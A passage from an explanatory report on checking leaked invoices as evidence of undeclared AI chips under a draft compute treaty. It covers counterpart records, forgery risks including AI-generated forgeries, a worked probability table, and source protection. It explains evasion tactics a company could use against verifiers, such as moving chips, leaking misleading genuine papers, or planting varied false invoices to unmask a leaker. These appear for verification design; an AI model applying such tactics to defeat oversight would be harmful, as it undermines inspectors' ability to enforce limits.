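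The supplier's ledger, the carrier's delivery note and the bank's payment record can then confirm the purchase. The verifier should request them directly from the organisations that keep them, without using the contact details on the leaked invoice. The collapse of the Italian food company Parmalat in 2003 shows why. Its auditors had accepted a letter on Bank of America's letterhead as confirmation that a subsidiary had almost €4 billion. The bank then said the letter was forged and the account did not exist.

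Finally, inspectors can visit the hall. If they find 10,000 working chips, it matters little whether the invoice was genuine. If they find only 8,000, the invoice may be false, or the company may have moved the other chips. The delivery and electricity records might show which explanation is more likely.

| Check | What it can expose | How a forgery could pass | Who may learn of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
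| Internal consistency | Wrong totals, dates or part numbers | The forger copies a real invoice | Only the verifier |
| Serial numbers | Numbers the manufacturer never issued | The forger copies numbers from real chips | The manufacturer |
| Counterpart records | A sale or payment that never happened | The supplier or bank helps the forger | The supplier, carrier or bank |
| Inspection | Missing or extra chips | The forger knows of unrelated undeclared chips | The company |

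### Forged and planted papers

As the Niger papers showed, forged documents can reach inspectors through governments as well as individuals. AI could make such forgeries much more common. *Algorithms of Evasion*, Arnold's 2026 paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, warns that states such as North Korea and Iran could use AI to mass-produce fraudulent documents and overwhelm manual checks. The paper is about sanctions evasion, but the same tools could produce a false invoice to incriminate a rival or a false resale invoice to explain away missing chips.

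An illustrative calculation shows which checks would be weakened most. Suppose half of the leaked invoices that reach a verifier are genuine. Internal checks pass 95% of the genuine invoices and 60% of the forgeries. The supplier's ledger confirms 90% of the genuine invoices but appears to confirm 2% of the forgeries. Suppose also that the two checks are independent.

| Situation | Chance that an invoice is genuine after passing internal checks | Chance after the supplier's ledger also confirms it |
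|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 61% | 99% |
| AI makes forgeries pass internal checks as often as genuine invoices | 50% | 98% |
| The same, and only one invoice in 20 is genuine | 5% | 70% |

Better forgeries would make the internal checks worthless but would barely weaken the supplier's confirmation. A large number of forgeries would be worse, because it would leave considerable doubt even after the supplier confirmed an invoice, and it would use up the checkers' time.

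Arnold recommends that banks use AI to search trade documents for details that don't make sense together. An example would be an invoice for liquid-cooled servers shipped to a hall without liquid cooling. Arnold also recommends that governments pool transaction data with the names disguised. The pooled data would probably be more useful for checking leaked invoices, because it would come from the banks' own records.

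A rival could also mislead the verifier with genuine documents, for example by leaking the invoice for 250 servers and withholding the credit note showing that the company returned them a month later. A company that suspected a leak could give each of several employees a slightly different false invoice. If the verifier quoted a detail from one version in an accusation, the company would learn who had leaked it and could discredit the accusation.

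### Protecting the source

Even a real invoice can identify the person who leaked it. Perhaps only five people have opened the file, and the company's document system may have recorded who they were and when they opened it. In 2017 the American news website The Intercept showed the US government a leaked intelligence report to check whether it was genuine. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. Investigators found that six people had printed the report and that one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had emailed the website from her work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

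A verifier can reduce the risk of exposing its source by never showing the company the leaked document and by hiding what it is trying to find out. Instead of asking the server maker about one invoice, it could request a whole quarter's sales to 40 customers. It could inspect the data hall as one of several visits that appear routine. It could also use the leak only to decide where to look, and base any accusation on the sales records and the chips it finds. These precautions work better if the verifier already makes such requests regularly, because a sudden new request would suggest a leak.

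Legal protection may also depend on who receives the document. American law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of the law. The immunity doesn't explicitly cover disclosures to international bodies, so an employee may be safer going to a lawyer or domestic regulator before sending a customer list or chip price to a treaty verifier. This is poor advice if the regulator's own government is hiding the chips.

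Protecting the source can also delay the investigation. At 40% utilisation, the 2,000 hidden chips would need about 15 days to pass the draft treaty's training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If the verifier waited 90 days for the next register update so that its questions would look routine, the company could complete six runs of that size.
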